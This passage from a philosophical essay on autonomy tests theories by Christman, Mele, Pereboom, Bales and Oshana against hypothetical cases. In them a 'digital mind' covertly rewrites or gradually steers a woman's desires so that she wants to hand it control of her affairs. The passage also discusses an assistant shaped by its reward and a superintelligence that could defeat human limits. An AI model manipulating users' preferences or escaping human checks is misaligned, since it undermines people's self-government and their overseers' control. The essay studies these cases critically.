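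It matters more for gradual steering. Ines could learn everything the digital mind had told her, and when, and see nothing wrong, since all of it was true. But the plan to steer her explains why she heard those facts and not others, so a description that omits it is hardly adequate. When she learns of the plan, she may well be appalled. The shaper worked on her attitude to delegating, but unless it also worked on her attitude to being steered, she can use that second attitude to judge her desire to delegate. Christman's theory handles this case better than Dworkin's because it doesn't require anyone to identify what subverted her reflection.

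The last requirement is that the desire fit into an acceptable life story. On Tuesday Ines guarded her independence, on Wednesday she wanted to give it up, and nothing in between gave her a reason to change. She could still say that she used to be anxious about control and that the digital mind cured her of it. Since the test is subjective, she decides whether this story is acceptable. One could argue that her identity over time includes the Tuesday values, and that no story organized by them can include the Wednesday desire. But this would also count against a woman who has a sudden religious conversion, or who comes home from a week in hospital wanting a different life, and people tell such stories about themselves and find them acceptable.

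Even if the requirement did exclude an abrupt rewrite, the steered Ines can recount forty months of small changes, and the Ines of the designed upbringing has had the same outlook since childhood. Christman himself had argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* that coherence isn't enough, against philosophers who hold that a person is autonomous when her desires, standards and principles form an integrated whole. He replied that conditioning could also produce this integration, and that someone could "coherently" manipulate an entire life just as they could a single set of desires.

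### How much alienation is too much

Quante doubts that non-alienation is a clear improvement on identification, which Christman had rejected as ambiguous, because he finds "alienation" similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a person doesn't wholeheartedly affirm a trait, or it can mean deep alienation, in which she rejects the trait so vehemently that she can no longer function as a unified person. Christman's condition is about as demanding as identification if every kind of alienation defeats autonomy, but it may be too weak if only deep alienation does.

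Quante thinks the charitable reading of Christman is that only deep alienation undermines autonomy. Suppose Ines learns about the overnight rewrite, dislikes her new desire and wishes she had never acquired it, but copes well enough. On this reading, she would still be autonomous with respect to that desire. She wouldn't be on a stricter reading, where milder alienation also undermines autonomy. But that reading would also imply that the many people who are a little ashamed of their ambition or temper aren't autonomous with respect to those traits.

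Quante also argues that disapproving of a trait doesn't by itself reduce a person's autonomy, because judging oneself harshly is a way of exercising it. He thinks the capacity for critical self-evaluation is what matters, whether the person ends up approving, disapproving or undecided. He proposes that we presume adults are autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The ordinary twin would still be presumed autonomous. News of an overnight rewrite would surely be a reason to doubt Ines's autonomy, but we would still have to decide whether the doubt was justified. Quante doesn't offer a complete list of the circumstances that defeat the presumption, and he thinks we could never be sure of having one.

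The review of *The Politics of Persons* makes a different objection, that reflection which never takes place can't make someone autonomous. On Christman's account, a woman could go her whole life without questioning her commitments and still be fully autonomous, provided that she wouldn't have felt alienated from them if she had. Other people could decide on her behalf what she would have concluded, which fits badly with Christman's insistence that people speak for themselves. A digital mind might predict her conclusions better than she could. It could check a planned change to her preferences against the 2009 conditions, discard any version that she would later reject, and carry out one that passed.

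### The six cases

The two versions give these verdicts, reading the 1991 conditions as being about the person while her desire was forming:

| Case | 1991 conditions | 2009 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight rewrite | Not autonomous | Depends on whether she would repudiate the desire |
| Rewrite with installed approval | Not autonomous | Autonomous, unless installed approval counts as distortion |
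| Gradual steering | Autonomous if she attends only to the drift; not if she learns the plan early | Depends on how she would take the news of the plan |
| Designed upbringing | Unclear | Autonomous if she would accept how she turned out |
| Unused power | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Ordinary twin | Autonomous | Autonomous if she would accept the desire |

The 1991 conditions are hard to apply to the designed upbringing because a small child has few values that would give her reason to resist anything. A child who reflected rationally on her schools and stories would be very unlike Ines at the same age. By the time Ines could really have objected, she already had the outlook that the digital mind intended.

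The 2009 conditions are easier to apply, because an adult does the reflecting. Christman imagines a woman who enjoys playing the piano and doesn't remember that the man who taught her also abused her as a child. Learning this would alienate her from her playing, so she isn't autonomous with respect to it even now. Ines might have the same reaction on learning that a digital mind had picked her friends. But if the digital mind had given her a broad education and a relaxed attitude to such arrangements, she could accept the result, as people often accept what their parents made of them. Christman would then have no reason to discount her acceptance.

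In the case of unused power, Ines's history contains only her own experience. However, both versions depend partly on what she would do in an imagined situation, where the digital mind is also present. If it would quietly calm her whenever she began to object, she would never object, whatever the real history of her desire. Christman can avoid this difficulty by treating such calming as a factor that inhibits or distorts reflection. We would then imagine her reflecting without interference, and the unused power would make no difference.

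The ordinary twin normally passes both versions, but she can fail, because nobody arranged her life to make her comfortable with the history of her wish to delegate. Suppose she discovers that the wish began as envy of her sister, and this disgusts her so much that she wants to be rid of the wish. Under the 2009 conditions, the wish is then not her own. Ines may still pass, even though a shaper produced both her desire and her contentment with its origin.

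## Whether an engineered preference differs from one left by an ordinary upbringing

On Christman's theory, Ines judges the history of her own desire, and a thorough shaper can make sure she judges it favorably. To avoid this, a theorist has to say which histories are bad regardless of what the person thinks of them. But the ordinary twin didn't choose her history either. Her job, her sister and her mistakes with money gave her the wish to delegate without her permission. If the digital mind's influence disqualifies Ines's desire, something must be wrong with that influence that isn't also wrong with the influences on her twin.

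### Ann, Beth and Chuck

Alfred Mele, one of Christman's critics, proposed an answer in 1995. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells the story that motivates it. Ann is an industrious scholar. Beth is not, though she is thriving in her own way. Their dean can't bear Beth's laxness, so he hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. The two women now value the same things equally firmly and differ only in their histories, yet it is natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that Beth's autonomy is badly impaired.

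Mele later told a darker version, which Cyr adapts. This Beth decided in high school that she was petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked for years to become the exceptionally sweet person she is. Chuck tortured animals as a boy and sometimes felt guilty about it, so he deliberately rid himself of the guilt. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and gives her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him.

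This is very close to Ines's overnight rewrite, but the murder makes the case harder to judge because we are reacting to a horrible act as well as to Beth's history. Chuck is also an unusual comparison because he made himself what he is. The ordinary twin never set out to become a woman who delegates, and most people's values come neither from a program of self-improvement nor from a team of psychologists. The story about the dean is a better guide to Ines, since Beth's new values there are respectable and the question is whether they are hers.

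### Bypassing and being stuck

For Mele, a person doesn't hold a value autonomously if she is compelled to have it, in a special sense that Weimer sets out. Two things are together enough for compulsion, apart from some exceptions:

- *Bypassing.* She came to have the value by a route that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. These include the abilities to assess and revise her values rationally, and to identify with values after informed reflection.
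- *Practical unsheddability.* As a result, she is stuck with the value. Her own psychology keeps her from bringing about the conditions in which she could shed it, and those conditions won't arise by themselves.

The bypassing doesn't count if she arranged it herself, for example by hiring a hypnotist to cure her fear of flying. It also doesn't count if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, unless she can't shed those attitudes and they also came from bypassing she never asked for.

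Mele needs both conditions, bypassing and being stuck with the attitude, because neither is enough alone. Martin Luther reportedly said of his convictions that he could do no other, and Weimer thinks it reasonable to regard them as Luther's own even if he was stuck with them. Bypassing alone is too common to disqualify a preference. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but has resistible urges every day and occasionally gives in. Suppose someone flashes subliminal messages at him that produce one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about 5 per cent of these extra urges. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose normally.

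The overnight rewrite plainly bypasses Ines's capacities. The shaper can't justify it by also installing her approval, because that approval comes from the same bypassing and, if she can't get rid of it, can't count as support. Mele's account therefore answers the case of the woman who knows everything and is content more firmly than Christman's later conditions do.

Ines has always hated paperwork, which gives her some reason to identify with her new wish. But if any support were enough, the exception for supporting attitudes would cover most rewrites, since a clever shaper can nearly always find something in a person's old outlook that favours the new desire. A defender of Mele should say that the old attitudes have to support the desire on balance. Ines's did not, because before the rewrite her attachment to her independence outweighed her dislike of paperwork.

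A shaper could also install a desire that Ines could shed with a month's effort, and rely on her contentment to keep her from trying. One could say that she can shed the desire but won't, or that she can't for practical purposes because her psychology gives her no motive to try. The second reading is broader, and is roughly how Bales applies Mele's idea. It creates little difficulty for Mele's account. It makes many of the ordinary twin's values unsheddable too, but that doesn't make them compelled unless they also came from bypassing. It would count against someone's lifelong fondness for a brand of tea if a jingle had put it there, but that verdict is not absurd.

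### Where bypassing gives out

Gradual steering works through Ines's reasoning, so Mele's condition doesn't count against it. Her desire may still not be autonomous, though. As Weimer points out, Mele describes one way a person can fail to hold a value autonomously, and there may be others.

The steering arguably involves some bypassing. On the evening after Ines files her taxes, the digital mind tells her how many hours people lose to paperwork, and her irritation affects how much weight she gives the fact without her assessing the irritation. But such influences are common. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, mentions that people tend to behave badly after disappointing news and to judge others more harshly near a bad smell, and we don't usually conclude that they have stopped being agents.

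A theorist might reply that the small pushes add up. As De Marco and Cyr roughly state it, the bypassing view requires that the bypassing made a significant change, and forty months of well-timed remarks made a large one. But the twin has also had years of tired evenings, and she may have done most of her thinking about money then. Her fatigue may have influenced her as much as the digital mind's timing influenced Ines. Adding up the unexamined influences would then count against both women.

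The designed upbringing raises a different difficulty, because a four-year-old has few capacities for assessing her values and so there is little to bypass. Mele's own example begins before birth. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. In her world, the laws of nature and the current state of the world determine everything that will happen, and she knows both. She creates a zygote that will develop into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about by his own decision. Another man, Bernie, is exactly like Ernie, but his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for what he does. De Marco and Cyr conclude that a bypassing view can't explain this, since nobody ever altered Ernie's attitudes without his knowledge.

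According to Bales, Mele briefly extends compulsion to created beings, who are compelled if their creator implants desires that they are practically unable to shed. On this reading people are arguably born with some compelled desires, such as those for food and warmth, but Bales thinks these do little harm in a life that contains many other desires. The idea could be extended to early childhood, so that a person's value is compelled if others gave it to her before she could assess it and she can't now get rid of it. This might disqualify the desire that Ines's designed upbringing gave her. It would also disqualify the faith of a woman whose loving parents took her to church every Sunday, if she could no longer lose it. The extended condition depends on when a person acquired a value and how hard it is to shed, and a designer's influence needn't differ from a parent's in either respect.

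### Nobody makes her first character

Some philosophers would accept that result and say that neither woman's will is her own. Robert Kane discusses *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose founder conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. They are content and wholehearted, and the founder calls the place "the freest place on earth". Kane replies that the members' wills are not their own because they did not originally create their purposes.

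Cyr argues that no one could meet this standard. Suppose a person acts freely only if she controlled how she came to have the character she acts from. She must have exercised that control through an earlier free act, which came from a character she must also have controlled, and so on back past her birth. Since people begin to exist at some point, anyone who ever acts freely must at first act from a character she had no say in. So a person's lack of control over her character can't by itself make her unfree, even if, like Beth, she was manipulated.

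Cyr illustrates this with Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Mark, a man with brain damage, receives an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. He can then adjust his tastes with an imaginary slider, and he uses it to fall in love. He worries that the choice isn't really his. Later he reflects that his parents and ten million ancestors are in his head as well, and wonders what difference another 4,000 could make.

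Cyr argues that free action can't require knowing where one's tastes came from, because ordinary people mostly don't know. He is answering the objection that Mark at least knows the origins of his. The rewrite with installed approval supports his argument. After the digital mind's full disclosure, Ines knows far more about the source of her desire than the twin knows about hers, but few people would call Ines more self-governing for that reason.

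Cyr accepts that manipulation can make a person less free. He treats freedom as a matter of degree, like control in tennis, where a novice has some control over where her serve lands and an expert has more. Beth has less control over what she is like than a typical adult, so she is less free. He thinks she still meets the minimum because she satisfies Frankfurt's conditions, and he quotes Frankfurt's reply to Fischer, which takes the same position.

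Cyr's argument defeats Kane's reason for excluding Beth, but it doesn't obviously defeat Mele's. Children and Beth both lack control over the character they act from. But Beth, unlike children, had already used working capacities to build a character, and the psychologists bypassed those capacities to destroy it. A historical theorist can consistently say that starting life with an unchosen character is harmless and that having one's character replaced is not. Cyr's argument is much stronger against anyone who objects to the designed upbringing, because the Ines who was raised that way never had another character to lose and has been building on her unchosen one for as long as her twin has.

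### Plum's murder, told four ways

Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases to argue that such lines can't be held. He is writing about whether responsibility is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. By responsibility he means "basic desert": a person deserves blame just because of what she knowingly did, whether or not blaming her would do any good. In each case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

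1. *The button.* Just before Plum considers whether to kill White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He sometimes reasons this selfishly without their help.
2. *The programming.* Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way. They can't control him directly afterward.
3. *The training.* Plum's home and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
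4. *Ordinary causes.* Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Plum always acts on a desire that he endorses, and he would act differently if he had different reasons. In Pereboom's button case, the neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of added selfishness will produce the decision, and they add exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about a large pay rise, he would have needed 16 units to make the same decision, so he would have spared White. The desire therefore isn't irresistible. Pereboom also stipulates that the equipment can't produce more than 15 units, so that readers don't assume the neuroscientists would have turned it up.

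Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him by pressing a button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next affects responsibility, so the Plum with a normal upbringing isn't responsible either. In every case, factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. The neuroscientists' intentions only made this easier to notice.

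In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna goes through Pereboom's series of cases backwards, starting with the Plum who grew up normally. He points out that this Plum is much like us: he can feel remorse or pride, went through a normal moral development, and understands other people's resentment. Someone with no settled view about determinism should regard it as an open question whether he is responsible. If no step in the series makes a difference, it is also an open question whether the Plum manipulated with a button is responsible. McKenna claims no more than that, and he admits that going through the cases in Pereboom's order has some intuitive force too.

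McKenna calls this a "hard-line" reply because it challenges the judgement that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible. On a "soft-line" reply, Plum isn't responsible because he lacks something that ordinary people have. McKenna thinks soft-line replies usually only postpone the problem, since once a philosopher says what Plum lacks, an opponent can describe a manipulator who supplies it. The shaper in Ines's cases supplies what one theory after another requires. Even a ban on bypassing doesn't solve the problem, since a shaper can comply with it by giving Ines a history of good arguments or a pleasant childhood.

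The same argument applies to Ines. Someone may find no relevant difference between the overnight rewrite and the designed upbringing, or between the designed upbringing and an ordinary life. If they are certain that the rewrite took away Ines's autonomy, they must conclude that the twin isn't autonomous either. They can also start from certainty that the twin is autonomous and conclude that Ines still is after the rewrite.

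But autonomy isn't basic desert, and the two directions don't keep the same strength. One can believe that nobody deserves blame in Pereboom's sense and still need to know whose decisions to respect and whom to protect from paternalism. A theory on which almost no adult governs herself would be useless for that purpose, and we have already required a plausible account of basic autonomy to include most adults. So Pereboom's argument is weaker when the subject is autonomy. McKenna's becomes stronger, because he had to begin with an open question about the ordinary Plum, whereas we can begin with some confidence about the twin. (If Buss and Westlund are right that accountability and self-government have the same minimal conditions, the gap is smaller, but their view concerns a more modest accountability than basic desert.)

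A theorist of autonomy therefore has more reason than Pereboom to look for a place to draw a line in the series. Mele draws one between the overnight rewrite and the designed upbringing. Anyone who also wants to exclude the designed upbringing must distinguish it from the twin's ordinary childhood, and the obvious difference is that someone intended its outcome.

### Whether it matters that someone meant it

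De Marco and Cyr survey several theories on which manipulation is harmful because a manipulator is involved. One of them, Gideon Yaffe's, explains why being manipulated could be worse than having bad luck. A manipulator tracks how his victim responds to reasons and would put her back on the course he intended if she strayed, whereas no one would do this if her situation were due to luck. The manipulated victim therefore has "fewer lives" open to her.

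Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last few years could have gone in ten ways. In some of them Ines's house move succeeds, and in others an accountant cheats her sister. The ordinary twin would have come to want delegation in four of the ten. The steered Ines would have come to want it in all ten, because the digital mind would have told her different truths in each. The twin therefore seems to have something that Ines lacks, even though neither was deceived or hypnotised.

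The same count can also treat power that was never used as manipulation. If the digital mind would have stepped in whenever Ines began to lose interest in delegating, then she too would have wanted to delegate in all ten, even though the digital mind never did anything. De Marco and Cyr raise this problem using Frankfurt's example of a neuroscientist who stands ready to control a man's choice but never needs to. They suggest requiring that the manipulator actually intervened. They also point out that a victim is no freer if the manipulator dies as soon as he has finished. A very capable manipulator could still have done the tracking in advance, while planning, as Diana does with Ernie.

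Other versions put the weight on different features of the manipulator:

- Robyn Waller holds that someone deserves less blame or praise for an act if another agent effectively intended it and brought it about by intervening, unless she herself got the other agent to intend it.
- Marcela Herdova asks how far one person has become another's tool. Signs of this include covert and non-consensual control, the controller's interest in the result, and a relationship in which influence runs only one way.
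- Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the causal source of the act, meaning the earlier factor that most reliably predicts it across changes in that factor and in the surrounding conditions. For Ernie's act, this is Diana's decision and not his own.

De Marco and Cyr object that Waller's principle covers too much. If a friend suggests that Carl eat a chocolate bar and he does, the friend intended the result and intervened to get it. Waller can say that Carl's responsibility is only slightly reduced, but her principle doesn't explain why Ernie's should be reduced much more.

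Their other objections use cases in which the change happens by accident or luck. Natalie starts out as sweet as Beth did, and an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way while she sleeps. In another case, the psychologists go to the wrong address and change the wrong woman's values. In a third, an incompetent beginner succeeds by a fluke, after which his other patients die or become obsessed with petting penguins. If Beth isn't responsible, these people don't seem to be either, but no one skillfully brought about their actions, and in the first two cases no one intended them to act that way.

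The table shows how Mele's bypassing condition and a simple version of the proposal about intentions apply to Ines's desire, assuming that she cannot get rid of the desire in every case where bypassing produced it.

| How she came to want delegation | Bypassing counts against it | A designer's intention counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The digital mind rewrites her overnight | Yes | Yes |
| A storm changes her overnight | Yes | No |
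| The digital mind meant to rewrite her neighbour | Yes | No |
| Gradual steering | No | Yes |
| Designed upbringing | No | Yes |
| Parents who raised her to want it | No | Yes |
| The twin's ordinary life | No | No |

Combining the two proposals, so that a desire counts as engineered in the objectionable sense if it fails either one, would cover too many cases. It would include all four of Ines's engineered cases and exclude the twin, but it would also include the daughter whose parents raised her to want what she wants. Parents intend their children to have certain values, intervene for years, and correct them when they stray. If intention is enough to make a desire engineered, many adults don't hold their religion or their work ethic autonomously.

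A defender could point to how much control the designer has. Parents usually have little, and their children often turn out differently than they planned. Across the ten possible histories, a strict upbringing might raise the number in which the daughter shares her parents' outlook from four to six, whereas a digital mind could raise it to ten. This is probably the best case for treating the designed upbringing differently, but it makes the difference one of degree, and some parents in closed communities come fairly close to ten. It also doesn't cover systems that shape people unintentionally, such as Alice's assistant, which soothed her out of wanting to eat better because its training rewarded her satisfaction. Yaffe's idea might cover her case, because he thinks tracking doesn't require intention.

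De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has to accept some counterintuitive result. They argue that cases other than natural accidents like Natalie's storm also favour bypassing views. But they don't claim that views about manipulators face more problems overall, and they grant that those views handle people designed from the start, like Ernie, better.

### What readers of such stories say

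These arguments rely heavily on people's intuitions, which psychologists can test by giving different readers different versions of a story. Deery and Nahmias cite two sets of experiments in support of their theory. In the first, by Phillips and Shaw (2015), readers judged how much to blame a manipulated person for what he did. In some versions he did what the manipulator intended, and in others his act was an accidental result of the manipulation. According to De Marco and Cyr, the difference in blame between the versions was small, and no one's values were reversed in the stories.

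In one story from Murray and Lombrozo's (2017) studies, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In a contrasting story with no manipulator, a nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and he flips the table over and kills the person in front of him, because he is the sort of man who would rather kill someone than be scalded. Deery and Nahmias take the results to show that people excuse an agent mainly when a manipulator effectively intended what he did. De Marco and Cyr reply that the drug changes what the first businessman wants, while the nut only reveals what the second was already like. Readers might therefore excuse the first man because he changed so much, whoever caused the change.

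Better-matched stories could separate the two explanations. One group of readers would learn that a digital mind rewrote Ines's wishes overnight, and another that a storm made the same change. Two more groups would read about the same childhood events, with one group told that someone designed them and the other that no one did. A large difference in both comparisons would suggest that people care about the intention itself. The readers should also answer a question about autonomy, such as whether the wish is really hers, since someone can think a person blameless and still think her desire is her own.

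Even a clear result would have limited use. A philosopher who calls a verdict intuitive is making a claim about how people react, and an experiment can show that she is wrong, or that people are reacting to a detail she overlooked. But it cannot show which distinctions people ought to draw. If most readers thought the storm and the digital mind equally bad for Ines's autonomy, defenders of the intention proposal could no longer claim that ordinary judgement supports them, but they could still argue that the readers were mistaken. If most readers thought the digital mind worse, their anger at it might have affected what they said about Ines.

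### Made to serve

Bales offers a reason why some designers would impair the autonomy of those they create while ordinary parents would not. He considers artificial systems that people might one day create as willing servants, and supposes that they matter morally and are roughly as cognitively sophisticated as humans. They enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. They have no desires unrelated to service. They have wanted to serve since they began to exist, so nobody overwrote an earlier outlook. In this respect they resemble the Ines of the designed upbringing more than the Ines of the rewrite.

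He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, given two assumptions. The first is that a complete theory of autonomy is relational, because we can't explain what slavery does to a person's autonomy without mentioning the slaveholder. The second is that the theory is sensitive to history, which he supports with the story of Ann and Beth. He acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial and doesn't try to settle the debate. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt will reject the second assumption and need not accept the conclusion.

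Bales suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its creator chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide, on reflection, how to pursue that flourishing. Another philosopher, Maciej Musiał, argues that choosing a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. Bales doubts this, just as he doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him.

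Bales objects partly to the content of the servants' desires. A servant wants to vacuum because someone else wants a clean room, and everything else it wants depends on other people's wants in the same way. Bales thinks such a being fails to respond properly to its own value, and so lacks the self-respect that autonomy requires. He also objects to the origin of the desires. The servants have them because this suits their creators, and he would object to that whatever the desires were for. He considers an outside influence on someone's desires illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for her agency. This gives him the principle that Dworkin never supplied. Physical laws and accidents can't disrespect anybody, so they don't threaten autonomy in this way, and neither do parents who want their child to flourish.

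The principle has trouble with the same cases as the other views about manipulators. Natalie was affected by a storm, which cannot disrespect anyone. A woman can learn to put herself last from thousands of people, none of whom meant to make a servant of her. Bales can still criticise the content of the woman's desires, and for Natalie he could use Mele's account, which he finds plausible enough. But disrespect would then be only one of several ways an influence can be illegitimate.

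Suppose a couple raise their daughter to defer to them because they want someone to keep house when they are old. By Bales's reasoning they have impaired her autonomy, even if she is happy and has never wanted anything else. The impairment is smaller than the servants', since he notes that even the most servile human keeps many independent desires. If the couple had raised her to defer because they sincerely thought it the best life for a woman, his objection to the origin of her desires would be weaker, but it would still have some force if they had left her little freedom to decide otherwise. His objection to the content of her desires would remain, but it would apply equally to a woman who was deferential without having been raised to be, so it doesn't distinguish an engineered preference from an ordinary one.

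Ines is not a servant in Bales's sense. She wants the digital mind to decide things for her own good, and in that respect it would be serving her. She also has plenty of other desires. So most of Bales's possible objections to her designed upbringing depend on why the digital mind designed it, which the case does not specify. It may have wanted control of her affairs for its own purposes, or it may have thought she would flourish this way and left her real room to disagree.

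Suppose two women had identical designed childhoods, one arranged by a self-interested digital mind and the other by a benevolent one. On Bales's principle, they could differ in autonomy even though neither they nor anyone who knew them could tell. A critic will say that the two women govern themselves equally well, and that the selfish designer wronged one of them without changing her condition, just as the parents who secretly bought their daughter's clothes wronged her without changing hers. Bales would probably answer with Joseph Raz's remark that autonomy is "in part a social ideal", so that being someone else's instrument is itself a way of failing to govern oneself. If Raz is right, examining the two women's minds or the events of their childhoods will not settle which of them is autonomous.

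## Oshana: autonomy as control secured by social relations

If being someone else's instrument is itself a way of failing to govern oneself, a theory of autonomy has to consider Ines's relations to other people as well as her mind. In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) argued against "internalist" theories, which consider only what goes on inside a person's head. She held that a person is autonomous only if certain relations hold between that person and the people around them. Oshana developed the view in her 2006 book, *Personal Autonomy in Society*, which analyses what makes a person autonomous rather than what makes a particular desire the person's own.

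### Six conditions

As Baumann (2008) explains in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Oshana thinks that an autonomous person is in actual control of her life, and that her social position gives her authority over the matters most important to its direction. The conditions in the 2006 book are, in outline:

- *Competence.* She can understand and evaluate herself, work out means to her ends, and think critically.
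- *Procedural independence.* She is free from factors that inhibit her reflection on herself.
- *Self-worth.* She regards herself as worthy of directing her own life.
- *Regulative control.* She can manage key aspects of her life against people or institutions that might try to control her coercively.
- *Adequate options.* She has a range of options that is adequate whatever she thinks of it. At the least, one of them must be something other than choosing not to be autonomous.
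- *Substantive independence.* She has certain material and psychological resources. She can pursue values that differ from those of people with influence over her, without risking reprisals bad enough to deter her. Nobody requires her to take responsibility for other people's needs unless her role makes that reasonable.

Oshana requires a person to acknowledge the main aspects of who she is, including any she dislikes, but not to endorse her desires or even to be free from alienation. So autonomy, on Oshana's account, doesn't require the approval that the shaper installed in Ines.

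The shaper can leave Ines competent, and can let her believe she is worthy of running her own life even though she prefers not to. It is as hard to say here as it was for Dworkin whether the shaper can leave her procedurally independent. But it can't meet the last three conditions by altering her mind. Regulative control requires that Ines actually be able to stop the digital mind from running her life, not just believe that she can.

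### Causal and constitutive views

Few philosophers now deny that other people affect how autonomous someone is, but there is disagreement about how. On a causally relational view, such as Christman's, social conditions matter because they help or hinder psychological capacities. A school that punishes curiosity threatens a girl's autonomy because she may never learn to question herself. On this view, if she learns to anyway, the school hasn't made her less autonomous.

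On a constitutively relational view, such as Oshana's, some social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Two women could have the same character, abilities and desires and still differ in autonomy, because only one of them could leave her husband without losing her children. Secure tenancy works in the same way. A tenant has it because of her lease and the courts that would enforce it, and she can't acquire it by trusting her landlord. Oshana thinks that autonomy is partly like this, though she keeps the psychological conditions too. (Some philosophers drop those and define autonomy by social relations alone.)

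Oshana's account requires certain social relations but doesn't restrict what an autonomous person may want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a newly released prisoner who is competent and now lives in good conditions but would rather go back to prison. Oshana counts him as autonomous, and he would lose his autonomy only if he got his wish. The ordinary twin's wish to hand over her affairs therefore doesn't count against her autonomy, as long as she hasn't acted on it.

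### People who accept their subordination

Oshana argues for her conditions mainly with cases. A slave may feel no deep alienation from his situation, so Christman's theory could count him as autonomous. Oshana thinks he clearly isn't, because he couldn't resist his master if he changed his mind and he has no adequate options.

In another case, a woman she calls "Taliban Woman" lives in extreme dependence out of piety. She is forbidden to earn her own living, and custody of her children belongs to their father, or to his male relatives if he dies. She has no say in how long her daughters go to school. She can travel only with permission and in the company of a male relative, and any show of independence brings swift and harsh punishment. Oshana denies that she is autonomous even if she endorses all of this, because her way of life continues only by the will of others. The rules would still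 apply to her if she no longer agreed with them. Similarly, Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

Suppose that Ines has irrevocably signed her affairs over to the digital mind, which now controls her daily life much as a feudal lord controlled the routine affairs of a serf. The digital mind has also made her delighted with this arrangement. For Oshana, her delight is irrelevant, because approving of the digital mind's authority over her gives her no authority of her own. Each attitude that the digital mind added could bring Ines closer to counting as self-governing on Frankfurt's theory, but not on Oshana's.

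A shaper might still exploit Oshana's description of the slave, who lacks the power to challenge people who might try to direct him against his wishes. The digital mind never directs the rewritten Ines against her wishes, because it changes them first. But Oshana's remarks about Taliban Woman suggest a reply. If the digital mind would rewrite Ines again once her wishes differed from its plans, she has no power to challenge it.

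These cases will persuade only people who share Oshana's intuitions about them, and Baumann doubts that everyone does. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, reports that feminists disagree even about a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement. Some consider her a model of autonomy, while Oshana considers her a central example of someone whose autonomy racism has diminished. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* argues that a proceduralist can also explain what is wrong in many cases of subservience, by applying content-neutral conditions to a person's past, present and future choices. A proceduralist could object to Ines's irrevocable signature because it prevents her from choosing later, and still accept a deferential life that leaves her able to reconsider.

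Baumann advises starting with what we want a concept of autonomy for, because our purpose already influences our intuitions. A theory on which no one in Ines's position is autonomous may be of little use to her bank in deciding whether to honour her signature, but it could be very useful to a friend who wants to know whether something has gone wrong in her life.

### A master who never interferes

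In the case of unused power, Ines and everyone else within the digital mind's reach still seem to lack regulative control, since they couldn't stop it if it decided to reshape them.

That depends on how we read the condition, which concerns people and institutions that *might* try to control her. If the digital mind will certainly never try, one could say that it isn't among those that might, and that Ines therefore meets the condition. She also faces no risk of reprisal, so she may have substantive independence as well.

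Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, gives a reason to read the condition more strictly. He argues that even if we could ensure that a superintelligent system cared about human interests, we would be like the pets of a kind owner. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to take account of people's interests as they themselves see them. Laws can interfere with citizens without dominating them, because citizens can contest the laws and, in the end, overthrow the government.

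Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be a dictator even if it interfered only for our own good. A system that asked what we wanted and then did it would be better, but we could not check its power if it stopped doing so, since people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat our attempts to limit it.

The hardest case for Sparrow is a system that would never want to act against us. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks the system would still dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If regulative control has to be secure in this sense, Ines lacks it no matter how well the digital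 mind behaves.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* disagrees, comparing a superintelligence to the laws of physics. The physical world carries out everything we do, yet we still think we control our actions. Someone has agency if she influences what she does, and she doesn't lose that influence just because something else can also influence or foresee her actions. But if something rewrites her brain, the resulting brain's decisions are not legitimately hers. By this standard, Ines's desire is her own when the power goes unused but not after the overnight rewrite. Most people would probably agree.

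The comparison with physics doesn't refute Sparrow, because people at a digital mind's mercy would have reason to please it, and nobody has reason to please gravity. But Sparrow is writing about freedom, so both could be right. Ines may be unfree, in Pettit's sense, while she holds a desire that is entirely her own. Baumann asks whether Oshana conflates autonomy with positive freedom, a question that matters most when power goes unused. Catriona Mackenzie has suggested that autonomy has several dimensions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes Oshana to be describing self-determination, which requires opportunities to make and carry out the important decisions of one's life. Another dimension is self-governance, which concerns a person's skills and capacities. Ines could then have self-governance but lack self-determination.

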